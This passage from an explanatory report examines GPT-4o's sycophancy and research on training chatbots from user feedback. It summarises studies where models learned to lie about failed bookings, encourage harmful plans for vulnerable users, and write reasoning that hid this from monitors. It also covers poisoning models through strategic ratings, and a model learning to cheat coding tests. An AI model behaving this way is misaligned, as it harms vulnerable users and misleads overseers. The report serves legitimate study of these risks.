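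These accounts are compatible. Training on side-by-side choices could have made GPT-4o more agreeable over several updates, while the primary reward limited this effect. The April changes could then have weakened that limit, which would explain why GG was already sycophantic and HH was more so.

But this sequence is a reconstruction, because OpenAI did not explain in either post where in training it used the side-by-side choices. If they were part of the primary reward, that reward may have encouraged some sycophancy as well as restraining it.

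It is also unclear how OpenAI used thumbs ratings before April 2025. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI apparently had not used them before as it did in April, since it had collected them for a couple of years. But in its first post, OpenAI described teaching its models with thumbs ratings as a normal part of its work. It may have previously used the ratings for something else, such as choosing fine-tuning examples, and made them a separate reward only in April.

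### Changes to the release process

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and A/B results looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. In its first post, it had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. It later told The Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted training to keep user signals from becoming too powerful.

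Outsiders can check only a few of these promises. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Such monitoring gives a faster warning than public complaints, but this warning still came after the release. OpenAI published known limitations with a voice update the same month, but its short release notes on changes to the tone of ChatGPT's main models in January, February and March 2026 include none.

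### GPT-5 and the protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and immediately removed GPT-4o. OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 also pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

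The launch and the sudden loss of GPT-4o angered many users, as the technology newsletter Platformer reported. One Reddit user told Altman that the upgrade had "killed off" someone they regarded as a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start", and reported that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI had not explained how praising what a user writes differs from sycophancy. The answer depends partly on whether the model also praises bad questions, which OpenAI's brief announcement did not cover.

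Some users plainly valued the warmth that made GPT-4o risky for others. A company relying on the protesters' feedback would have brought GPT-4o back, while one relying on complaints about HH would have moved further from it. Neither group's feedback showed OpenAI how a typical user felt or whether the model people preferred was good for them.

Earlier research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives reason to doubt that return visits show benefit. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that judged success by usage would have counted the people doing worst as its most successful users.

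### Renewed interest in user signals

In October 2025 Turley warned employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

In December Altman followed with a "code red" memo. According to Schechner and colleagues, he made improving the model through "better use of user signals" the top priority and wrote that OpenAI should lead rankings such as LM Arena. That goal is also risky because Arena voters strongly prefer unsafe replies to proper refusals. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and could now benefit from the signals. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing,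 so that ChatGPT could become warmer without becoming too agreeable.

OpenAI still mentioned user feedback in 2026. It wrote in its release notes that a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's main models, directly reflected feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. The company did not specify whether it had trained on ratings or had only read complaints and changed the model in response. In January, it had also shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 after observing that users preferred faster replies. Users may prefer a faster reply without noticing that it is less accurate.

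Another update that March reduced teaser-style endings, such as a promise to reveal three more things if the user asks. These endings probably encouraged people to keep chatting. OpenAI did not explain where they had come from.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that feedback from people who preferred the model's warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

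The 0.1 percent figure is a poor measure of GPT-4o's appeal. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if the percentage covers all ChatGPT users, most of them could not choose it. Even 0.1 percent of the 800 million weekly users that The New York Times reported in November 2025 would be about 800,000 people, although fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day.

Before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of supporters was begging Altman to keep it. One supporter wrote that every model could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Business customers could still use the model in custom chatbots until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page.

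The campaign was still active in October. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that one supporter had proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces) so that others could run it. OpenAI had scheduled the earliest API version for withdrawal on 23 October. The remaining GPT-4o service in the API will close on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

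Legal proceedings may produce better evidence about how OpenAI trained the model. On 12 June 2026, the New York attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that it covers records on sycophancy and on how OpenAI keeps users engaged. In October, eight states sued the company in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarizes their claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. OpenAI responded that it has built strong protections for young users and continues to improve them. If the subpoenaed records include reward weights or comparisons between candidate models, they could show how much user signals influenced GPT-4o's behavior.

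### User approval as a cause

The strongest evidence in this case is about how OpenAI chose which model to release. Users preferred HH in a live comparison, so OpenAI released it, but within days the company judged it too faulty to keep. Real users can therefore prefer a model that its developers consider worse.

The evidence that training on approval made GPT-4o sycophantic is weaker. It consists of OpenAI's preliminary diagnosis and employees' accounts, with no published comparison of models trained identically except for the user signals. Some of the warmth was also deliberate, because the Model Behavior team had spent years making ChatGPT sound less like a cautious robot and more like a warm friend. OpenAI's explanation is still plausible, because Meta's experiment with hearts shows that even a small reward based on user reactions can change a chatbot's tone.

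GPT-4o already flattered users to some extent, and the April update made it do so more often and more extravagantly. This was a change in default behavior, since it flattered people in ordinary conversations, without a role-play or an attempted jailbreak. Neither OpenAI nor the employees who spoke to the newspapers traced the change to role-play or jailbroken chats in the training data. The case therefore doesn't show that behavior elicited by jailbreaks can become a default. Evidence for that would require a model to start doing something unprompted that earlier versions did only when a particular context elicited it.

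## How much can a small minority of users change a model?

OpenAI released its April 2025 update because users in its tests preferred it on average. But training on approval can teach a model something that only a few users like and most would object to. Some of these users sincerely prefer replies that are bad for them. Others vote strategically to change what the model tells everyone else.

### Four simulated settings

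In the main study of honest users, by Williams and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to lie about failed bookings. The simulated users rewarded something harmful in each of the study's four settings, including booking.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit or plan, such as drug use or theft | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
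| Booking | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A pleasant experience after trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, enough that no run used the same one twice. In each round the Llama model held a new batch of conversations, and a simulated user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the top sixteenth of the conversations as liked and the bottom sixteenth as disliked, then trained the model on both groups with KTO, which needs only these labels. They began the next round with the updated model. They stopped when the ratings leveled off and examined the highest-rated version, which a company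 would probably choose.

The original model gave few harmful replies in most of the settings, and KTO could reinforce only replies the model produced. The researchers were therefore surprised by how quickly harmful behavior appeared. The behavior then grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and reassured her that nobody would notice.

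### When only 2 percent of users reward harm

In these first runs, every user rewarded the harmful reply, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into those who were "gameable", meaning a model could get a positive rating from them by harmful means, and those who were not. The model saw short notes on each user, as if from earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

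Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It treated gameable users about as badly when they were rare as when they were common. In a separate check, a user asked one of the trained models about trying methamphetamine. When the model had no notes about the user, it firmly advised against the drug. After the researchers added two lines describing the user as dependent on the chatbot and inclined to take its word as absolute truth, the model recommended it.

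The selection formula shows why the size of the group matters so little when the model can tell its members from other users. Suppose gameable users like an encouraging reply 90 percent of the time and a cautious one 30 percent, while other users like the encouraging reply 5 percent of the time and the cautious one 60 percent. If the model can't tell the groups apart, encouragement earns more likes overall only when gameable users are more than about 48 percent of the population. If it can, each round of the idealized filter triples the odds of encouragement for gameable users and divides them by 12 for everyone else, whatever each group's share.

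The group still has to supply enough examples for the model to learn from. In an online summary of the study, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of examples probably matters more than their percentage. They point out that a model can learn to talk about Paris without 5 percent of its training data being about Paris. They did not test this separately, but if they are right, large companies would be more exposed, since 2 percent of a million conversations is 20,000.

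The notes about gullibility may seem to give the answer away, so the researchers tried other cues, with half of the users gameable:

- When the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, the model learned to encourage harm for users who liked red and not for those who liked blue. It learned this faster than with the original notes, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
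- Without notes, the model picked up clear differences in how the users wrote. When the differences were subtle, it had trouble after one message but not after two.
- When both groups began with identical messages, the model had to work out a user's type during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

Deleting sensitive notes from a user's profile would therefore not remove the problem, because almost anything that correlates with how a person rates replies can be a cue. Paid raters are harder to target because the model normally has no information about who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

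### Why standard tests missed it

The researchers ran the trained models through two public sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. The first sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests an answer. The second checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences and measures how offensive the completions are.

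Even models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2 percent of the therapy users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The test prompts didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behavior, so the models answered them as they would an ordinary user.

However, the behavior carried over from the training conversations to new topics within a setting and sometimes to other settings. For example, a model trained on harmful advice also lied consistently about bookings. The tests measured narrow forms of sycophancy and toxicity that did not resemble what the models had learned.

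A developer could instead have a language model review replies to conversations like those used in training. In the study, this caught open encouragement and extreme agreement but often missed subtle steering. Outside evaluators would struggle to do this because they don't have the training conversations. The developer could also run ordinary safety tests with real users' stored notes attached. In replies to readers of the summary, the researchers thought this would be cheap enough to do regularly and would catch some of the harmful behavior, but probably not all.

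### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix safety data from HH-RLHF and a similar public dataset into every round of training. Even when safety data made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, harmful behavior fell only a little. Scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests did improve, so a company relying on those tests would have concluded that the mixture was working.

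The second was a filter that used GPT-4o-mini to reject harmful conversations before they could serve as positive examples. The researchers tried a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in some versions they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and combining the better ones brought no further gain.

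In therapy and politics, the model learned the harmful behavior even though the filter recognized most of the harmful conversations. By the end of the therapy runs, GPT-4o-mini was rejecting nearly everything the model wrote. The researchers think the model extrapolated from the mild examples that passed. Among acceptable replies, the slightly more indulgent ones had higher ratings, and the model became more indulgent than any example in its training data. If they are right, a company that removes every harmful example also has to check that the remaining ones don't consistently favor the more harmful of two acceptable replies.

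The booking filter failed for a different reason. GPT-4o-mini had access to the tool's error and was instructed that hiding an error from the user was deceptive, so it rejected the false confirmations, and the model stopped making them. The model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, which the filter usually let through. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll gives the example of a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The model replied that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

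A traveler who gets a false confirmation will find out when they have no ticket, but a user who has been talked out of a trip may never learn that the tool failed. Carroll compares the situation to whack-a-mole. Users still gave low ratings when the model reported an error, so blocking one way of avoiding such reports didn't stop training from rewarding others.

### Distorted reasoning

The researchers also asked trained models to write out their reasoning before replying, which the models had not done during training. They compared these reasoning traces for the same user with different notes about him. In one case, a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine asked whether a small dose would help him through the week. When the notes marked him as dependent on the chatbot, the trace described supporting his drug use as a therapist's duty. When they marked him as open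 to change, the trace included a plan to warn him about relapse.

In the traces, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. According to the notes in an extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took the drug. The model still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts, and in one trace it dismissed the doctors as wrong. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of constructing arguments for what they already want to do. In rare cases, a trace openly described exploiting the user's weaknesses.

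A written trace may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. The researchers also used an unusually insistent prompt, with repeated requests for the model's deeper motives, because milder prompts produced vague answers. That prompt may have contributed to some of the more dramatic statements. Still, a monitor that searched traces for bad intentions would have missed most of these cases, since the traces usually expressed concern for the user's well-being.

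### Objections and later tests

The most obvious weakness is that language models played all the users. Some circumstances were also contrived. The booking tool always failed, and harmful choices in the advice setting led to better ratings afterward, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. They reply that they were testing whether manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not how often it does. They add that only a small minority of real users would have to rate replies this way.

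This second reply is convincing for therapy, where the experiments included a case in which only a small minority of users rewarded the harmful behavior. In the advice and political settings, the experiments used only populations in which everyone rewarded it. Whether those users are a minority matters less to the argument for booking, because no user can see what the tool is doing.

The researchers found similar effects in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the 8-billion-parameter model may not be unusually easy to corrupt. They spent less time adjusting the training for the Gemma-2 models, though, and all these models are small compared with the leading models of 2026.

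In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) examined the effect of model size more closely. They adapted the therapy, advice and political settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their simulated users were gameable, so they did not repeat the 2 percent test. They measured how much more harmfully each model came to treat gameable users than other users.

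Larger models learned less of this selective harm in therapy but more of it in advice and politics. The correlations with model size were −0.84 for therapy, 0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics, where 1 means that the larger model always showed more of this harm and −1 that it always showed less.

The difference arose largely because the therapy prompt gave the model the role of a therapist and stated the user's weaknesses openly. In the advice setting, the model had to infer those weaknesses from the user's approval-seeking writing style. When Eshuijs and colleagues added a therapist role and explicit notes about the user to the advice setting, and removed the differences in writing style, the results came close to those for therapy. The larger models apparently responded better to an open warning that a user was vulnerable, but they were also better at exploiting hints of vulnerability.

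The training method probably matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning that compares five replies to the same prompt. If all five are safe, the model has nothing harmful to learn from. Williams and colleagues instead picked the best and worst from a pool of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it earned a high rating. A company that collects likes from millions of conversations is closer to the Williams setup, because its logs will contain even very unusual replies.

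Safety training gave some protection in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no selective harm. But this protection was hard to measure in advance. Several models treated both groups alike at first, then came to treat them very differently during training. Of seven existing safety benchmarks, the researchers found only a sycophancy test useful for predicting the outcome, mainly in the advice setting.

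This later study also simulated its users. One language model supplied their ratings, and a second model's estimates of their satisfaction often differed from those ratings.

Some evidence from real people points the same way. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead paid raters about factual and coding questions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes another, by Sabour and colleagues, in which people took advice from chatbots with a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the chatbots as helpful. The researchers gave the chatbots this objective; the chatbots did not learn it from ratings. The experiment therefore shows only that people can approve of an adviser that is working against them.

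Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on companion apps that were publicly known to optimize for user feedback. They think Chai's training for engagement may have contributed to one of these cases. But companion apps differ from general chatbots in many other ways, such as their users and the characters they offer, so the cases can't show whether optimizing for feedback caused the harm. The researchers did not train on real users' ratings because repeatedly deploying models would have been very costly and, in settings like these, ethically doubtful.

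### Votes meant to change the model

Data poisoning means deliberately adding training examples to change a model's behavior. Earlier studies of attacks on preference data mostly assumed that the attacker could write both the prompt and the reply. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with an ordinary account, who can only write prompts and rate the replies. The attacker got the model to include chosen false or unsafe content in some replies, then rated those replies positively.

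The researchers mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary feedback and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them with KTO. They then tested it with plain questions that left out the attacker's instructions. In one test, 200 of 2,000 training examples came from the attacker, and the model treated an invented animal as real in 65 percent of its multiple-choice answers, up from 5 percent. For false financial news, the share rose from 34 to 81 percent. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack.

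The number of the attacker's ratings mattered more than their share of the data. About 100 were enough for a statistically significant effect. When the researchers mixed them with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false news 73 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's ratings all push the model in one direction, while most ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them.

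The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40 percent of them from the attacker, the model went back to what it had known before about the animal and the financial news. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, false content appeared in 16 percent of answers. Insecure programming was an exception, with the model using a known unsafe setting in 60 percent of its solutions after only 200 of the attacker's ratings. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favor something it already does occasionally than to overturn what it knows.

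They also tried DPO, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. They consider the results comparable, but their figures are far lower: 11 percent for multiple-choice questions and 5 percent for free answers. A company's exposure can therefore depend heavily on how it uses its ratings.

These experiments trained small models directly on the ratings. A commercial system might first use the ratings to train a reward model, combine its score with others and screen out suspicious accounts. Hillel and colleagues could not test such safeguards, and they did not test mixing in more than 100 ordinary examples for each of the attacker's. They contacted major providers to help address the weakness.

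*SAFER* (2025) is further evidence that a few consistent labels can outweigh many random ones. The researchers reversed between 0.5 and 5 percent of the choices used to train a reward model. Reversing choices at random barely changed the model's scores, but reversing those most relevant to safety made it worse at judging safety. At some of these levels, its judgment of ordinary chat stayed about the same. The 572 complaints about refusals in WildChat had a similar effect without any attacker, because those users all objected to the same thing.

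### Helpers and trolls

Meta studied hostile feedback using BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it put on a public website in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Adults in the United States could like or dislike the chatbot's messages and give a reason for a dislike. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) analyzes the data from the first three and a half months, which Meta released for research.

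The company expected some visitors to cause trouble. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) separates cooperative users from several kinds of trolls. Some trolls labeled every message as safe, some labeled every message as unsafe, and others tested the chatbot's limits with difficult inputs. Methods that considered everything a user had done worked better than methods that judged each message separately, because a single odd rating may be a mistake, but a user who gives many probably isn't trying to help.

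According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), these user-based methods also did little damage when all the users were helpers, but they failed against certain trolls, including "gaslight trolls," who provided only unsafe messages.

To judge users by their whole record, a company has to know which ratings came from the same person. Anthropic separates rated conversations from the user's identity, which protects privacy but also hides patterns that would expose a troll, unless the company checks ratings beforehand or keeps an anonymous link between them. Judging users by their record also offers little protection against the harm that Williams and colleagues found, since a gameable user rates honestly and may have an ordinary record.

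In March 2016 Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, after trolls got it to post racist messages. They did this partly through a function that repeated whatever they told it to, but Tay later used some of their language unprompted, according to the AI Incident Database. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had promised at launch that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and that the company's apology did not explain what it had overlooked. It is therefore unclear how Tay learned from users or whether their approval played any part.

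### What gives a minority leverage

A small group has more influence when other people rarely vote. Suppose 1 percent of replies go to people who put a heart on one reply in ten, while everyone else puts a heart on one in a thousand. The small group would supply about half of all the hearts. Side-by-side comparisons are less exposed to this imbalance if the company decides who sees them and most of those people pick a reply. When millions of users make these choices every day, a few hundred who choose strategically have little influence, except on subjects that hardly anyone else asks about.

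Companies can add to the effect when they prepare the data. Han and colleagues raised the share of replies with a heart to one in ten. At the natural rate, a company would need about 100 million messages to find the 100,000 hearts in their training set. It would use all the messages with hearts but fewer than 1 percent of the rest. A message with a heart would then be more than 100 times as likely to enter the training data as one without, so a strategic voter can be fairly sure that a positive vote will count. This kind of upsampling does not, however, change any group's share of the hearts.

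A vote's influence also depends on its context. A hundred votes for a bad pancake recipe compete with those of everyone else who asked for pancakes, while a hundred votes about an obscure company or an unusual piece of software may be the only ones on the subject. Gameable users' ratings also have more influence if their messages or stored notes set them apart, because the model can learn from those ratings without changing how it treats anyone else. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot's memory of a user could make this targeting very specific. In principle, people could train a model, even unintentionally, to behave harmfully only toward users with their own profile.

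A minority's influence also depends on how many votes each person can cast. With a limit of five votes per account, the roughly 100 ratings that Hillel and colleagues needed would require about 20 accounts. That makes an attack harder but not impossible, and stops a few enthusiasts from dominating the data by accident. The limit would do little about gameable users, who could have the same effect with a few honest votes each.

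A listener at Carroll's talk asked whether a company could identify users whose feedback can be gamed and exclude them from training. Carroll thought this might be possible, because the traits that made a user vulnerable sometimes appeared in the trained model's reasoning. But the company would have to judge which of its customers are easily manipulated, and it would lose their other feedback, including any on replies that had harmed them.

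## By what routes could a jailbreak or role-play become default behavior?

In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model encouraged harmful plans only for users its notes marked as gameable, and still gave everyone else good advice. Role-play and jailbreaks could work the same way. Even if users rewarded a behavior thousands of times in chats where they had asked for it, the model might learn to show it only in such chats. The behavior would become the default only if something separated it from the requests that brought it out.

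### Why the default may not move

Suppose a user asks for a recipe in the voice of a pirate cook and puts a heart on the reply, and the company stores the request with the reply. Training on this record makes pirate talk more likely when a user asks for it. In the selection formula, the new probability of a reply depends only on its old probability and its approval rate for the same prompt. Hearts on pirate recipes therefore don't change the model's default replies to plain recipe requests.

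Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this argument in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then did both on unrelated prompts. In a second run, they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test. The model almost never answered in Spanish, though it still often used capitals. When the added prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

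They also trained on an even mix of Spanish and French answers. Without any added prompt, the model answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When the Spanish examples carried the prompt about Spanish, it reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising. An instruction to speak Spanish already makes a Spanish answer likely, so training on that answer does less to change how the model speaks in general. A role-play request in a chat log should have the same effect, especially if the current model wrote the reply, because it has little left to learn from a reply it already gave in that context. The protection is probably weaker for replies from an older model. A jailbreak that worked on the older model may fail on its successor, in which case the compliant reply would be unlikely for the newer model even with the jailbreak in the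 prompt.

The context also has to explain the behavior. In experiments with code that contained hidden security flaws, a prompt that described the flaws kept the model from becoming harmful more broadly. A similar prompt that didn't mention the flaws failed to do this, as did an arbitrary string. A role-play request usually describes the behavior it asks for, so it may be better at keeping that behavior from becoming default than a jailbreak that disguises its purpose. A character's name can be enough if the model has already learned about the character. After the researchers taught a small model that Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction, although a similar test with a character called Alice worked less well.

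Even a good description protects only against the behavior it describes. A prompt that called the model malicious prevented most of the broader harm, but the model still wrote insecure code once the prompt was removed. Other prompts could bring out the suppressed traits fairly easily, and harmful answers occasionally appeared even without such prompts. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, not reinforcement learning.

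### Missing context

The protection disappears if the training example leaves out the jailbreak or role-play prompt that elicited the reply. The reply then looks like an answer to a plain request, so the model learns to answer plain requests that way.

Developers often shorten long chats, which can separate a role-play reply from the request that prompted it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) kept only the last five messages before each reply. A role-play request in the opening message is therefore missing by the time the model answers the user's fourth message. In their experiments on rewriting replies, Liu and colleagues used excerpts of two user messages and two replies, with no earlier context.

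A chat excerpt that omits the user's request for a pirate may still contain earlier pirate talk, which can teach the model to continue the style but not to start it. The request may also never have been in the transcript, because the user made it in custom instructions or in another chat that the chatbot's memory carried over. Then even the first reply can be in character for no visible reason. A summary has the same effect if it keeps the topic but leaves out the request. Outsiders generally can't tell whether a company's training records include custom instructions or memory.

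Researchers use this mechanism on purpose in a method called context distillation. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a model answers without a special prompt, and a second copy that can see the prompt scores each token of the answer. Training then moves the first model toward the second copy's choices. On a test of recognizing hateful messages, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 30.7 percent without the special prompt and 69.5 percent with it. After 50 training steps, it scored 83.1 percent without the prompt. A company that drops role-play requests from the chats it trains on would be doing a cruder version of this by accident.

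Removing bad outputs from the training data may not be enough to keep a prompted behavior from becoming the default. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt urged the model to pass every test, even by writing special code for the incorrect one, and the model cheated this way 28 percent of the time. The researchers then kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and checked many of them by hand. After fine-tuning on these solutions without the system prompt, the model cheated more often than before, but when the prompt was left in, it cheated less.

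The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages and stated an intention to pass them in about a third. Training without the prompt taught the model to think about passing tests when nobody had urged it to. The researchers did not test this explanation by training on the solutions alone.

The effect also depended on how often the model cheated before training. Training on the same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1, which had started with a high rate. Even in GPT-4.1, training without the prompt left more cheating than training with it. The researchers tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat. A later study, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*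 (2025), also found that encouraging misbehavior during data collection and then removing the encouragement for training strongly induces misbehavior.

### Learning from the user's next message

Context can also come from later in the chat. Kleine Buening and colleagues train a model on what users write after a reply, without any ratings. The model first answers a prompt x with a reply y, and the user responds with a message o. The same model then recalculates how likely each token of its reply would have been if it had seen o beforehand. The training signal for token i is

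log p(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) − log p(y_i | x, earlier tokens)

Tokens that become more likely given the user's later message get a positive signal, and those that become less likely get a negative one. If a user asks for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get a strongly negative signal. The update applies to the original prompt, without the later message, so the model learns to write more formally the next time someone wants help with a work email.

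This usually helps, because people tend to correct real mistakes. On about 50,000 interactions from WildChat, the method improved most scores for four small models. But it also trains the model to do from the start what a user asked for only later. Suppose the model refuses a plain request and the user replies with a role-play that gets around the refusal. Given that reply, the words of the refusal could become less likely, and training would then weaken the refusal of the plain request. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test this case, and their main benchmarks did not measure refusals. They warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish harmless signals from adversarial ones.

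### A reward model that pools contexts

Jailbreak or role-play behavior can become the default even when a company keeps the full context of each chat, if its reward model doesn't distinguish between contexts. Reinforcement learning applies the reward model to new prompts, including those with no jailbreak or role-play, so preferences learned from jailbroken chats can affect replies to ordinary prompts too.

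A hypothetical log has 100,000 jailbroken chats, and the model complies in half of them. Users like 2 percent of the compliant replies and 0.1 percent of the refusals, which gives 1,000 liked compliant replies and 50 liked refusals. The log also has 100,000 plain harmful requests, and the model complies with only 0.1 percent of them. At the same approval rates, these give two liked compliant replies and about 100 liked refusals. Nearly all of the reward model's data on user approval of compliance therefore comes from the jailbroken chats.

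If the reward model pools the two contexts and uses the logarithm of the approval rate as its score, it scores compliance ln 20, or about 3.0, above refusal everywhere. With β = 1 and no opposing reward, the optimal policy under this reward model has 20 times the original odds of compliance, so the rate of compliance with plain harmful requests rises from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent.

A safety reward can cancel this increase. If it scores refusal 3.0 points above compliance on the same prompts, refusal and compliance have equal total scores and the rate stays at 0.1 percent. A larger gap in favor of refusal lowers the rate.

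| Safety reward's advantage for refusal | Compliance with β = 1 | Compliance with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 29% |
| 2 points | 0.27% | 0.73% |
| 3 points | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 5 points | 0.013% | 0.002% |

Lowering β weakens the limit on drift, so the model moves further toward whichever reply has the higher total reward. This makes a gap in the safety reward more harmful, but it also makes a sufficient safety reward more effective.

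The safety reward works only on the prompts it covers. Suppose it exactly cancels the approval reward on 90 percent of plain harmful requests and has no effect on the rest. With β = 1, compliance stays at 0.1 percent on the covered requests and rises to 2 percent on the others, for an average of about 0.3 percent. The uncovered tenth accounts for more than two-thirds of all compliance. The uncovered requests might be in a less common language, or their harm might become clear only late in a conversation. Some behavior may not be covered at all because nobody classed it as a safety problem, as with sycophancy in OpenAI's release tests before April 2025.

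Meta's experiment with hearts may have had a gap of this kind. Han and colleagues applied the safety reward to adversarial prompts written for safety training. If the real conversations used for the heart reward included a harmful request, only the heart reward would have ranked the replies to it. They do not report how many such requests there were, and training on the safety prompts may have taught the model to handle them safely anyway.

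A reward model can score the same behavior differently in different contexts, because it takes the conversation as input. To learn the difference, however, it needs ratings of that behavior both inside and outside the role-play or jailbreak. For pirate talk, those ratings would eventually arrive. If the chatbot began to use it in ordinary recipes, most readers wouldn't give those replies a heart, and the next reward model could learn that pirate talk is welcome only on request. Ratings don't correct harmful compliance in this way, because people who ask for something harmful directly, without a jailbreak or role-play, are often pleased to get it. A reward model that gives harmful compliance the same score in both contexts may therefore predict approval accurately, and only a separate safety reward would count against the behavior.

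### Shared weights

A model uses the same weights for every conversation, so training it to role-play a pirate changes weights that it also uses to answer ordinary requests for recipes.

For a small training step, a standard approximation gives the size of this effect. Let g(x,y) be the direction in which the weights have to move to make reply y to prompt x more likely. A step of size η in that direction changes the log-probability of another reply y′ to another prompt x′ by about

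η · g(x,y) · g(x′,y′)

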